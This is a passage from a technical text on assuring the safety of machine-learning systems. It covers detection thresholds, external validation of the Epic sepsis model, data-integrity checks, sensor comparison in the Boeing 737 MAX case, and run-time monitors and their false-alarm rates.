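Correlated errors can also weaken a safeguard within the system. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that must be 80 per cent accurate, which the system achieves by taking the majority result over several frames. If each frame is right 80 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94 per cent of the time. If glare affects all five frames in the same way, the figure stays at 80 per cent. Tests on single images cannot distinguish these cases, so the developer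 needs to test whole sequences.

### Choosing the decision threshold

The detector gives each possible vehicle a score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the car miss fewer lorries but brake more often for shadows and bridges. Needless braking is also dangerous, because the car behind may not stop in time.

Suppose a stationary lorry is present on one in every 10,000 stretches of motorway. In a million stretches, the car meets 100 lorries, and tests predict these results:

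| Threshold | Lorries missed | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 15,000 |

If a missed lorry is 1,000 times as bad as one needless braking, the middle threshold does the least harm, with a total of 3,000 units against 5,200 and 15,200 for the other two. If it is only 100 times as bad, a threshold of 0.9 is best, and if it is 20,000 times as bad, 0.2 is best. The test results do not determine this weighting, so somebody has to judge how much harm each kind of error does, and nobody can recover that judgement from the software later.

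Suppose a car hits a lorry and the log shows that the detector gave the lorry a score of 0.4. The threshold was 0.5, so the system disregarded the detection. The developer may have accepted this risk for a good reason, or an engineer may have kept a default value that nobody examined. Only a record made at the time can show which. The sample log entry in AMLAS records a threshold chosen to keep false positives in the development data below a given number. The entry should also give the number of missed hazards the developer accepted in return, the alternatives it considered and the person who approved the choice.

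Developers often summarise a model's performance across all thresholds as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots the share of real cases detected against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Because the AUC covers every threshold, it does not show how the system performs at the threshold in use. Kroll and colleagues add that good component scores are necessary but not enough to establish safety.

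### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, is a well-documented case of a medical model that did worse in outside tests. Every 15 minutes, it estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

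The researchers applied the model to past records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent, and caught 843 sepsis cases, about one for every eight flagged stays. It missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67 per cent. Flagging 18 per cent of stays at random would have caught about 18 per cent of the cases, so the model did only slightly better than chance. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have made the most difference for them.

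Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic's results differed from the study's partly because the two defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. An accuracy figure depends on what the testers count as a correct answer, so the test record should give that definition next to the result. The model's performance also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

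The 2021 results are for an old version of the model. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which uses a different type of model and trains on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They used scores from live operation and ran the old version silently alongside. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it was better at every site. This time the outside results broadly agreed with Epic's own, which were 0.83 to 0.86.

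The improvement is real, but the AUC again leaves out much of what a hospital needs to know. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the four sites needed thresholds of 14, 29, 37 and 35. Michigan, which needed 14, would have missed more cases if it had copied the threshold of 35 from another site. At these thresholds, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

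The result also depends on what is counted, as it did with the 30 images of one lorry. The 60 per cent applies to whole hospital visits, in which the model has many chances to raise an alert (a median of 93 scores per patient at Michigan). When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each score separately on whether sepsis followed within four hours, the model caught only 25 to 44 per cent at the same thresholds.

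The study also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on scores at that stage. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases, so catching 60 per cent of the remaining cases means catching 42 of every 100 overall. The exclusion is reasonable for judging the model within its limits, but a hospital that plans its staffing around the 60 per cent figure will overestimate how many cases the model catches.

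The new figures also have limitations. The researchers counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. The model's alerts may have prompted some of those orders, which would make it look more accurate than it is. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. According to Epic, as of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

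### Why road miles alone cannot prove safety

A hospital can test a model on thousands of sepsis cases in a year. Fatal road crashes are much rarer per mile, and this makes the same statistics far more demanding. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves by driving alone. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse takes

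$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as safe as people, or 400 years for the same fleet. The software would change many times in that period, and strictly speaking each new version would have to start again.

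Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods as well, and that some uncertainty will remain however they test. The argument is sound for deaths, but it assumes that developers learn only from what happens to occur on the road. Scenario testing avoids this by dividing the risk into parts:

$$\text{failures per km} = \sum_{s} (\text{encounters with } s \text{ per km}) \times (\text{chance of failure in } s)$$

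Suppose a car meets a stationary lorry in fog once in a million kilometres. Gathering 3,000 such encounters on the road would take 3 billion km. On a test track, the developer can stage them in a few months and, if the car handles them all without failure, claim at most one failure per billion kilometres from this scenario. This claim depends on the estimated encounter rate being right and the staged encounters resembling the real ones. The calculation also leaves out every scenario that nobody thought of, which is why ISO 21448 still calls for long-term driving on varied roads.

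Simulation makes the repetitions cheaper still, and engineers can vary the speed, the fog and the lorry's position. But a million simulated approaches that use the same inaccurate model of fog all share its error, so the trials are extremely correlated. Hawkins and colleagues note that simulators often handle sensor noise poorly, including reflections in lidar, and that tyre friction and wear are hard to simulate. They require evidence that a simulator represents the real operating environment. For the fog limit, the developer could repeat a sample of the simulated approaches on the track and compare the distances at which the detector first reports the lorry.

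The third reply uses data from fleets already in service. Non-fatal injuries are much more common than deaths, so measuring them takes far fewer miles. At Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the requirement is only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. A team from the company, Kusano and colleagues (2025), compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same areas and reported 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse.

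This is much better evidence than anyone had in 2016, although it comes from the operator and depends on how well the human benchmark matches the taxis' routes. It can't show whether the taxis cause fewer deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would cause only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Fewer serious injuries will plausibly mean fewer deaths, but this assumes that the system's rare failures are no deadlier than a person's. Fleet data are also available only after release, and they average over conditions just as a test set does, so if the taxis seldom drive in fog, the data contain little evidence about their safety in fog.

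## Checking the integrity of data

Test results depend on data integrity, which means that the data are complete, correct, current, traceable and unaltered. The 3,000 clean approaches in fog are useless as evidence if half of them took place in clear air and someone misfiled them. They are almost as useless if the detector trained on images of the same lorry from the same mornings. The car also depends on data integrity when it is on the road, because even a perfect detector will fail if its camera keeps sending an image from two seconds ago.

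A developer can follow the data from collection to the detector's output and put a check at each point:

| Point on the path | What can go wrong | Check | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Files from an unknown source or a faulty camera | Compare the files with a list of drives, cameras and dates | Source, date, place and camera for each file |
| Labelling | Missing or wrong boxes | A second annotator redoes a sample | Sample size and error rate in each condition |
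| Division into sets | Near-copies in both training and test data | Divide by drive, then search for copies | Drives in each set, copies removed |
| Training and release | Engineers use the wrong version of the data | Match the data to the model before release | One locked version each of data, code and model |
| Sensors in the car | Frozen, late or miscalibrated readings | Range, freshness, calibration and agreement with other sensors | Time and result of each check, with the readings |
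| Preparation in the car | Sizes, units or codes that differ from those in training | Run the same stored images through both programs | Software versions and any differences |
| Model output | A box outside the image, or an old box sent again | Range and timing of each output | Output, score and time |

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish a series of standards on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259. Its second part, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists characteristics such as accuracy, completeness, currentness, traceability and representativeness. A developer can measure these in training and test data, live inputs and the model's outputs. The developer chooses the relevant characteristics, sets acceptance criteria, and reports the measurements and whether the data meet the criteria. The fifth part, *Artificial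 intelligence* (2025), covers how an organisation's governing body should oversee this work. Because developers set their own criteria, an investigator needs to see the report as well as the claim that a developer followed the standard.

### Training and test data

Engineers who discover that a camera was out of focus for a month can remove its images only if they know which ones it took. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a forensic investigators' guide to the traces that AI systems leave, lists records that may show where data came from and how they changed. These include the raw files, access logs, correspondence with data sellers, partly prepared data and the programs that processed the data. A supplier may still have some of these records after the developer has deleted its own copies. For hospital laboratories, *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning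 in Laboratory Medicine* recommends that each release have a locked model version and a record of the data and software behind it.

A label audit measures how often the annotators were wrong. Suppose a second annotator redoes 500 randomly chosen images and finds 15 with a missing or wrong box. The estimated error rate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 5 per cent. As with the tests, each condition in the written limits needs its own sample. The National Academies suggest measuring annotators' error rates in a trial collection before deciding how much data to collect.

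Annotators and detectors also tend to miss the same vehicles. In the test set of 10,000 labelled vehicles, the detector missed 100. Suppose the annotators overlooked another 100 pale lorries in fog that the detector also missed. The measured miss rate is still 1 per cent, although the detector really missed 200 vehicles out of 10,100, or about 2 per cent. A second annotator looking at the same image will probably overlook the same lorry, so a better check is a lidar recording or a later image from the same drive, when the lorry was closer.

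Duplicates can hide errors too. A camera may take 30 images a second, and successive images are nearly identical. If engineers divide the images at random, many test images will have a near-copy in the training set. Suppose 5,000 of the 10,000 test vehicles are in such images, and the detector finds all of them because it trained on the near-copies. If it misses 100 vehicles in the whole test, all 100 are among the other 5,000, so engineers should expect a miss rate of 2 per cent on new roads, not the measured 1 per cent. They can largely prevent this problem by assigning each drive entirely to the training set or the test set. They should still search for copies afterwards, because two drives may pass the same parked lorry.

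Counting the images in each condition, as AMLAS recommends, reveals under-represented conditions only if the images are described correctly. If a camera clock is set to universal time in a region seven hours behind, it records a six o'clock sunset as one in the morning. The count then shows plenty of night driving and no low sun. Engineers can catch this error by calculating the sun's height for each drive and comparing it with a few of the images.

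Errors can also enter when programmers rewrite the image-preparation software to run on the car's computer. If the new version resizes images differently, the detector receives slightly different inputs from those in its tests. *The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* describes an experiment with every combination of several cleaning methods for training and test data. It recommends choosing models that perform well across many combinations, since live data may later be prepared differently. That is sensible, but a developer who controls both versions of the software can also compare their outputs directly.

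Deliberate tampering is harder to find. Staeves and colleagues consider training sets too large to search by hand for malicious changes, and existing automated searches too unreliable. Developers therefore have to rely mainly on restricting who can change the data and on logging every change.

### Live inputs

A range check rejects impossible readings, such as a road speed of 900 km/h, but it does not catch wrong readings that are plausible. If a supplier changes a speed signal from kilometres to miles per hour, a reading of 80 becomes 50, which is also an ordinary speed. Each message therefore needs to include its unit and format version, and the receiving software should reject messages in a version it does not recognise.

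Every image needs a timestamp and a counter so that the car can check that it is new. If the camera's software puts new timestamps on an old image, the car can still detect the repeat by comparing pixels, because electronic noise makes any two real images differ slightly, even when the car is standing still. The sensors' clocks must also agree. If the car is travelling at 130 km/h and the radar's clock is off by 0.1 seconds, the radar and camera positions for a stationary lorry will differ by 3.6 m.

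Calibration links a sensor's readings to the real world. If a knock turns the camera by 2 degrees, a lorry 60 m away will appear about 2.1 m to the side of its true position, which may be enough to put it in the next lane. The car can check the camera's angle against lane markings or the radar. It can also compare the road signs on its map with those the camera reads, and treat the map as out of date if several in a row differ.

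Medical inputs often change for administrative reasons. Scientific American cites hospitals switching laboratory providers as one reason algorithms become less effective. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability* adds new batches of chemical reagents, new analysers and changed coding practices. In pathology, where models analyse images of tissue, *High Time for Pathology AI* calls for an impact assessment whenever a department changes its scanner, staining or software. Each update should also have a named approver, an audit trail and a plan for reverting to the old version.

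Some of these changes leave every value looking normal. If a new interface swaps two columns of blood results, both may stay within range, but their statistical pattern will change. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* swapped columns and added random noise in hospital records to test methods for finding such changes. It then looked for shifts over rolling 14-day windows. This kind of check may find a faulty interface, but probably only after the model has assessed many patients with the wrong data.

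Well-documented accidents in which bad inputs alone caused a learned system's error are hard to find in the public record for 2024 to 2026. Such accidents may be more common than the record suggests, because investigators cannot tell a data error from a model error when nobody kept the inputs.

Data can change without being corrupt. According to *An operational guide to translational clinical machine learning in academic medical centers*, hospitals began using new diagnosis codes during the coronavirus pandemic. Prediction models trained on earlier records performed worse from 2020 onwards because both the mix of codes and the relationships between them had changed. Every new code would have passed a check against the current code list. Checking against the list from the model's training would have flagged the new codes, but not the changed relationships between the old ones.

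### Invalid data and unfamiliar scenes

If a camera freezes on an image of an empty motorway, its data is invalid because the image no longer shows the road ahead. A sharp, current image of an overturned lorry is valid, but the detector may never have been trained on one. The car may fail to brake in either case. An engineer can repair the camera to fix the first problem, while the second calls for more training data or a tighter limit on the system's operation.

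Integrity checks can establish that an image is current, complete and from the right camera, but not that the detector will interpret it correctly. Out-of-distribution detection addresses this problem by comparing inputs with the training data, though it is unreliable. It also cannot replace integrity checks, because a frozen image of an ordinary motorway can resemble the training data despite being out of date.

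It can be difficult to tell whether a poor image is valid data or an integrity problem. One useful test is whether repairing, cleaning or replacing the source would change the data. Wiping a dirty lens improves the image, so dirt is an integrity problem. An image washed out by a low sun is valid, because a new camera of the same type would not improve it.

### Comparing two speed sources

A sensor can send wrong readings that pass every check on that sensor alone. Comparing them with readings from an independent source may reveal the error. Suppose the motorway system measures its speed from the wheels and compares it ten times a second with the speed from a satellite receiver. The figures that follow are illustrative, because real tolerances depend on the sensors.

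If a garage fits larger tyres without updating the car's settings, each turn of a wheel carries the car further than the software calculates, so the speed derived from the wheel sensors is too low. The readings from all four wheels still match because they depend on the same wrong setting. The satellite receiver does not use that setting, so comparing its speed with the wheel speed can reveal the error.

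In fog, the system caps the speed at 80 km/h and needs to stop within 60 m. The engineers must decide how large a difference between the two sources to tolerate. They find that healthy sources differ randomly, with a standard deviation of 1.5 km/h. They also assume that the satellite speed may be 1 km/h too low. If the wheel speed is 80 km/h, the car's true speed can then reach 81 km/h plus the tolerance before the check detects anything:

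| Tolerance | Healthy readings outside it, per hour | Highest undetected true speed | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km/h | About 1,600 | 84 km/h | 57 m |
| 5 km/h | About 30 | 86 km/h | 59.5 m |
| 10 km/h | Practically none | 91 km/h | 66 m |

With a tolerance of 10 km/h, the car can hit the lorry at about 30 km/h without the check detecting a problem. A tolerance of 5 km/h is just tight enough, but it uses nearly all of the safety margin in the fog limit.

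Even with a 5 km/h tolerance, acting on every reading would cause about 30 false alarms an hour. The engineers therefore require the disagreement to last for one second, or ten readings in a row. Random noise will practically never cause this, but a wheel slipping on ice or a satellite signal reflected by buildings might. A 3 km/h tolerance would turn more of these disturbances into alarms. The car would slow down for no visible reason, and drivers would learn to ignore the warning. Waiting longer would also reduce false alarms, but at 80 km/h the car travels another 22 m for every extra second.

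When two speed sources disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. The system therefore assumes that the higher speed is correct, slows the car until that speed is below the cap, warns the driver and records a maintenance item. If the disagreement lasts ten seconds, it prompts the driver to take over. In a tunnel there is no satellite signal, so the system cannot compare the speeds and the car is in a degraded state. The log should then record the check as unavailable instead of passed.

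### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), the flight-control function in the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, had no such comparison. MCAS was not a learned function, but a trained network that relied on the same sensor would have received the same false reading.

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the flight-control function MCAS pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but the original MCAS used only one at a time. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020), published before the final Ethiopian accident report, concluded that false data from a single sensor had activated MCAS.

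On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor without noticing. Investigators could not determine whether the airline staff who installed it had carried out the installation test properly. According to Arkansas Online (2019), the left sensor's reading differed from the right one's by 21 degrees shortly after take-off. Bellamy (2019) reports that the misaligned sensor fed false inputs to MCAS during the flight. Each time the pilots corrected the nose-down movement and released the trim switch, MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

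The aircraft checked its sensors for electrical faults, such as a broken wire. The miscalibrated sensor had none, so the computer marked its readings as valid. The FAA calls such readings "valid erroneous" data. An alert for disagreement between the sensors worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional display. Even where it worked, the alert only informed the pilots and did not stop MCAS.

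Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight, turns on a warning light and records a maintenance item. Boeing based the 5.5-degree threshold on the sensors' tolerances and normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. The separate alert to the pilots now works on every aircraft and appears when the sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The Lion Air difference of 21 degrees was well above both thresholds.

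If the software detects an electrical failure in one sensor, MCAS continues with the other and the comparison between them stops. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then make only one limited movement. Disabling MCAS is also reasonable because the pilots can fly without it, whereas a driverless car that detects that its cameras may be unreliable can't switch them off and keep driving.

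### What an investigator should establish

The investigator first needs to establish whether the inputs were accurate, which requires evidence beyond the car's own log. The investigator can compare the log with independent evidence, such as another driver's camera footage, a weather record or a bench test of the recovered sensor. If the inputs were accurate and the detector still missed the lorry, the investigator then examines the system's capability and limits.

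A log without alarms may mean that every check passed or that no check was running. Some 737 MAX aircraft, for example, lacked a working alert. Logs should therefore record passes as well as failures. The investigator also needs each check's tolerance and persistence time from the installed software, since these may differ from the values in the design documents.

If a check did report a problem, the next step is to find out who received the report and what they did. The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same kind of sensor trouble on its previous flight, when the crew switched off the automatic trim and landed safely. According to Arkansas Online, investigators concluded that the airline should have grounded the aircraft after an earlier fault.

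The investigator should list everyone who could have altered the data, including annotators, data suppliers, map providers, repair shops and anyone able to send a software update. Staeves and colleagues recommend searching for records from every stage of the system's life, whichever stage is under suspicion. They note that differences between the developer's copy of the software and the installed copy can be essential evidence. Established forensic methods can show where data came from and whether someone replaced the model during installation. Working out how a change in the training data affected the model's behaviour still requires new methods, so an investigator may be able to prove that someone altered the data but not that the alteration caused the crash.

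## Detecting in operation that the system has left its limits

A car can drive out of its validated limits even when all its data are sound. A run-time monitor is a component that checks, during operation, whether inputs, outputs or conditions are still within limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the context, the data flow, the model's inferences and properties of the model such as its latency (how long it takes to produce an answer). No single monitor covers all of these, and each kind has blind spots:

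| Monitor | What it catches | What it misses | How developers can validate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of a condition | Speed, place or weather outside a written limit | Errors inside the limits, and conditions without a sensor | Compare its readings with a reference instrument on both sides of the limit |
| Sensor self-diagnosis | A blocked lens or a lost signal | Wrong readings that look normal, and difficult scenes | Create the defect on purpose, such as mud on part of the lens |
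| Distance from the training data | Images unlike those in training | Errors on familiar images, and new objects with familiar features | Hold some kinds of object back from training and count how many it flags |
| Model uncertainty | Cases in which the model has no clear answer | Confident errors | Compare its probabilities with observed frequencies in each condition |
| Plausibility of outputs | Impossible sizes, positions or changes | Consistent errors | Replay recorded drives with and without inserted errors |
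| Backup controller with a switch | Commands that would leave no safe way out | Hazards that its own sensors miss | Verify the switching rule and the backup, including their timing |

### Conditions and sensors

The simplest monitor compares a reading with a written limit. For example, a satellite receiver and a map can show whether a car is on a motorway, and a visibility sensor can show whether visibility has dropped below 150 m. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can check such rules line by line, which makes certification possible.

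Reliable readings of operating conditions are hard to get. If the car estimates fog from camera images, the estimate may come from another learned component with errors of its own, as the National Academies warn. NHTSA's open case on Tesla concerns software that is meant to detect reduced visibility. The National Academies committee suggests collecting examples of all the ways a system could leave its domain, so that the examples "surround" the domain, and training a detector on them. The developer then has to find a detector setting that catches nearly every departure without too many false alarms.

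A system may have no sensor for some of its limits. Dario and colleagues built monitors for a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The written limits covered the aircraft's position, the runway markings, obstructions and the weather. The data contained nothing about the weather, and the monitor for these limits checked only the aircraft's position and angle. Adding artificial fog to the images did not change those readings, so this monitor could not detect the fog.

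A camera can also check itself for faults. If one corner of the image stays the same while the rest changes, something is probably covering the lens, and the car is in a degraded state. But a clean camera facing a low sun passes this check, just as the miscalibrated sensor on the Lion Air aircraft passed its electrical checks.

### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution detector gains little by comparing a new image with the training data pixel by pixel, because two images of the same lorry can differ in almost every pixel. Many methods therefore use features, the numbers that the network computes in its last layers. The developer runs the training images through the network and calculates the average features $\mu_c$ for each class *c*, together with a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new image with features *z*, the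 squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$D^2 = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

The monitor raises an alarm if *D* exceeds a threshold, for example the value that 1 per cent of ordinary images exceed.

The matrix gives extra weight to unusual combinations of feature values. Suppose there is one class and two features, roughly brightness and contrast, which had a correlation of 0.8 in training. An image two standard deviations above average in both has a distance of 2.1. An image two standard deviations above average in brightness and two below in contrast, as a foggy image might be, has a distance of 6.3.

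In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that unusual features are a poor sign of an unfamiliar input. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so it gave them similar features. A developer can run the same kind of test with vehicles held back from training. The National Academies caution, however, that the result applies only if future unfamiliar inputs resemble the held-back examples.

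### Uncertainty and implausible outputs

The detector's scores are another source of evidence, provided they are well calibrated, meaning that 90 per cent of the boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a vehicle. Calibration takes comparatively little data, but the National Academies stress that the data must resemble what the system will meet in service. As with miss rates, the developer has to check calibration separately for each condition, because boxes with a score of 0.9 can be right 90 per cent of the time overall but only 70 per cent of the time in fog.

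A missed lorry is harder to detect because the model draws no box around it, so there is no confidence score to check. The developer can instead run several separately trained models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. This takes more computing power, and models trained on similar data tend to miss the same things.

Plausibility checks flag outputs that cannot be right. A lorry 60 m away should be about 83 pixels wide, so if its box is 20 pixels wide, either the box or the distance is wrong. Checks across frames can flag a lorry that vanishes from one frame to the next, or repeated changes of classification like those in the Tempe collision. Plausibility checks cannot catch a lorry that the detector never reports, because the outputs are still consistent.

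### How well the monitors predict errors

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic runway images. The first checked the aircraft's position and angle, and the second flagged images with unusual brightness, colour or detail. The third compared the network's internal features with the ranges recorded for correct detections. The runway detector got 202 out of every 1,000 images wrong. Together the monitors rejected 97 of these 202, or 48 per cent, but they also rejected 311 images that the detector got right.

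Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41 per cent of the errors. The first two monitors did hardly better than chance, since about 22 and 21 per cent of the images they rejected contained errors, compared with 20 per cent of all images and 38 per cent of those the feature monitor rejected. The appearance monitor was a simple one, chosen to illustrate the principle, and Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use. The position monitor is still worth having, because nobody has evidence that the detector works outside the validated limits, even if it happens to be right there.

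In the thickest artificial fog, the appearance monitor rejected 95 per cent of the images and caught nearly all the errors, although the detector was still right on 71 per cent of those images. The monitor correctly identified the fog but did not show whether the detector could still work in it.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict whether a widely used object detector had missed at least one person in a photograph. On 2,693 everyday photographs from the COCO collection, three out-of-distribution detectors had AUCs of 0.525 to 0.543. Their own monitor, trained on examples of the object detector's successes and failures, had an AUC of 0.929. It compares the object detector's features with those of a second, general-purpose image network. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the object detector found 84.5 per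 cent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, up from 64.3 per cent in all images.

The comparison is uneven because the out-of-distribution detectors were not trained on failures. The advantage also shrank in new conditions. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found rose only from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent, and across six unfamiliar kinds of image the average rose from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for new kinds of image as well, which contradicts its results. The monitor protects people in the images it rejects only if the car responds to the rejection.

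Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026) report similar results for medical imaging in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*. They used scans from 500 patients to test monitors for a liver-outlining program already in clinical use. Expert readers judged that 18 of the outlines needed major editing or were unusable. Three methods that used the model's output scores had AUCs of 0.37 to 0.64, while two that measured agreement among outlines from five versions of the model had AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00.

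The better of these two caught all 18 failures, but with so few failures, a monitor that misses 15 per cent of them on average would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 18. The researchers had set the better monitor's threshold with scans from another 400 patients, including 52 failures. A hospital may have to find new failures and reset the threshold whenever the model changes.

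Agreement between models is misleading when they share a weakness. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) used five models to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. The detector was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans, and all five models agreed with it on 138 of those. Most of those 138 scans showed very slight bleeding or something that closely resembled bleeding.

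*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally do worse at finding a model's own failures. *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (Shu, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing checks on chest X-ray models struggle with subtle errors on familiar kinds of image. A developer should therefore use an out-of-distribution detector only to detect unfamiliar inputs, and tune a separate monitor on known failures.

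### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also accept that the learned component will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm it can do. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally runs the system, a monitor checks whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary, and a simpler backup controller takes over if it is. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, covers this approach under the name run-time assurance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents it as a complement to testing where complete verification is infeasible.

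The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still avoid a collision. Suppose a car's backup can only brake in its lane, and needs 52 m to stop from 80 km/h on a dry road. If the monitor measures the clear road ahead every 0.1 seconds, the car travels 2.2 m between checks, so the monitor must switch when about 54 m remains. If it waits until 40 m, the backup will brake as designed but still hit a stationary lorry at about 44 km/h.

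*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two views of what engineers must verify. Some engineers verify the backup, the monitor and the switch thoroughly so that the learned controller can remain unverified. Others assume nothing about the backup and have the system check each planned manoeuvre during operation, so that it can always return to the last trajectory it found safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. In one of its case studies, the architecture prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands.

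These guarantees depend on the monitor having correct obstacle positions. If it uses the same detector as the learned controller and that detector misses the lorry, the monitor treats the road as clear and never switches to the backup. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate learned components can share faults, and that using different algorithms or kinds of sensor reduces this risk. In the example, the monitor could measure the clear distance with lidar instead of the camera.

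### Why most alarms can be false

Monitors look for rare events, so even an accurate one can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is outside the limits, and a monitor flags 95 per cent of those frames and 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 are outside the limits and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the remaining 99,900. The share of alarms that are true is

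$$\frac{95}{95+999} \approx 9\%$$

At 30 frames a second, the car would produce those 999 false alarms in less than an hour.

The better liver monitor had the same problem. In the larger test group, it caught all 13 failures among 400 scans but also flagged about 46 good outlines, so only 22 per cent of its alarms were true. Fang and colleagues found that running the extra check on scans in which the brain-bleed detector had reported no bleeding was worthwhile where 30 per cent of patients had bleeding. Where only 5 per cent did, a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent outweighed a 0.41 per cent relative gain in accuracy.

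The monitor can also use a persistence rule, like the one that required ten disagreeing speed readings in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, requiring three flagged frames in a row would cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million. The monitor would still catch 86 per cent of three-frame stretches outside the limits, nearly all its alarms would be true, and the delay would be a tenth of a second.

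Real errors come in clusters, because a shadow or spray from a lorry can affect many frames. If a fifth of the false alarms come from disturbances that last long enough to satisfy the rule, about 200 of the 999 remain. Even if the rule lost no true alarms, only about a third of all alarms would then be true. Waiting two seconds would remove more of these disturbances, but at 80 km/h the car travels 44 m in that time. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) analyses the same trade-off mathematically for software that predicts how vehicles will move, and notes that stricter control of false alarms often increases the delay.

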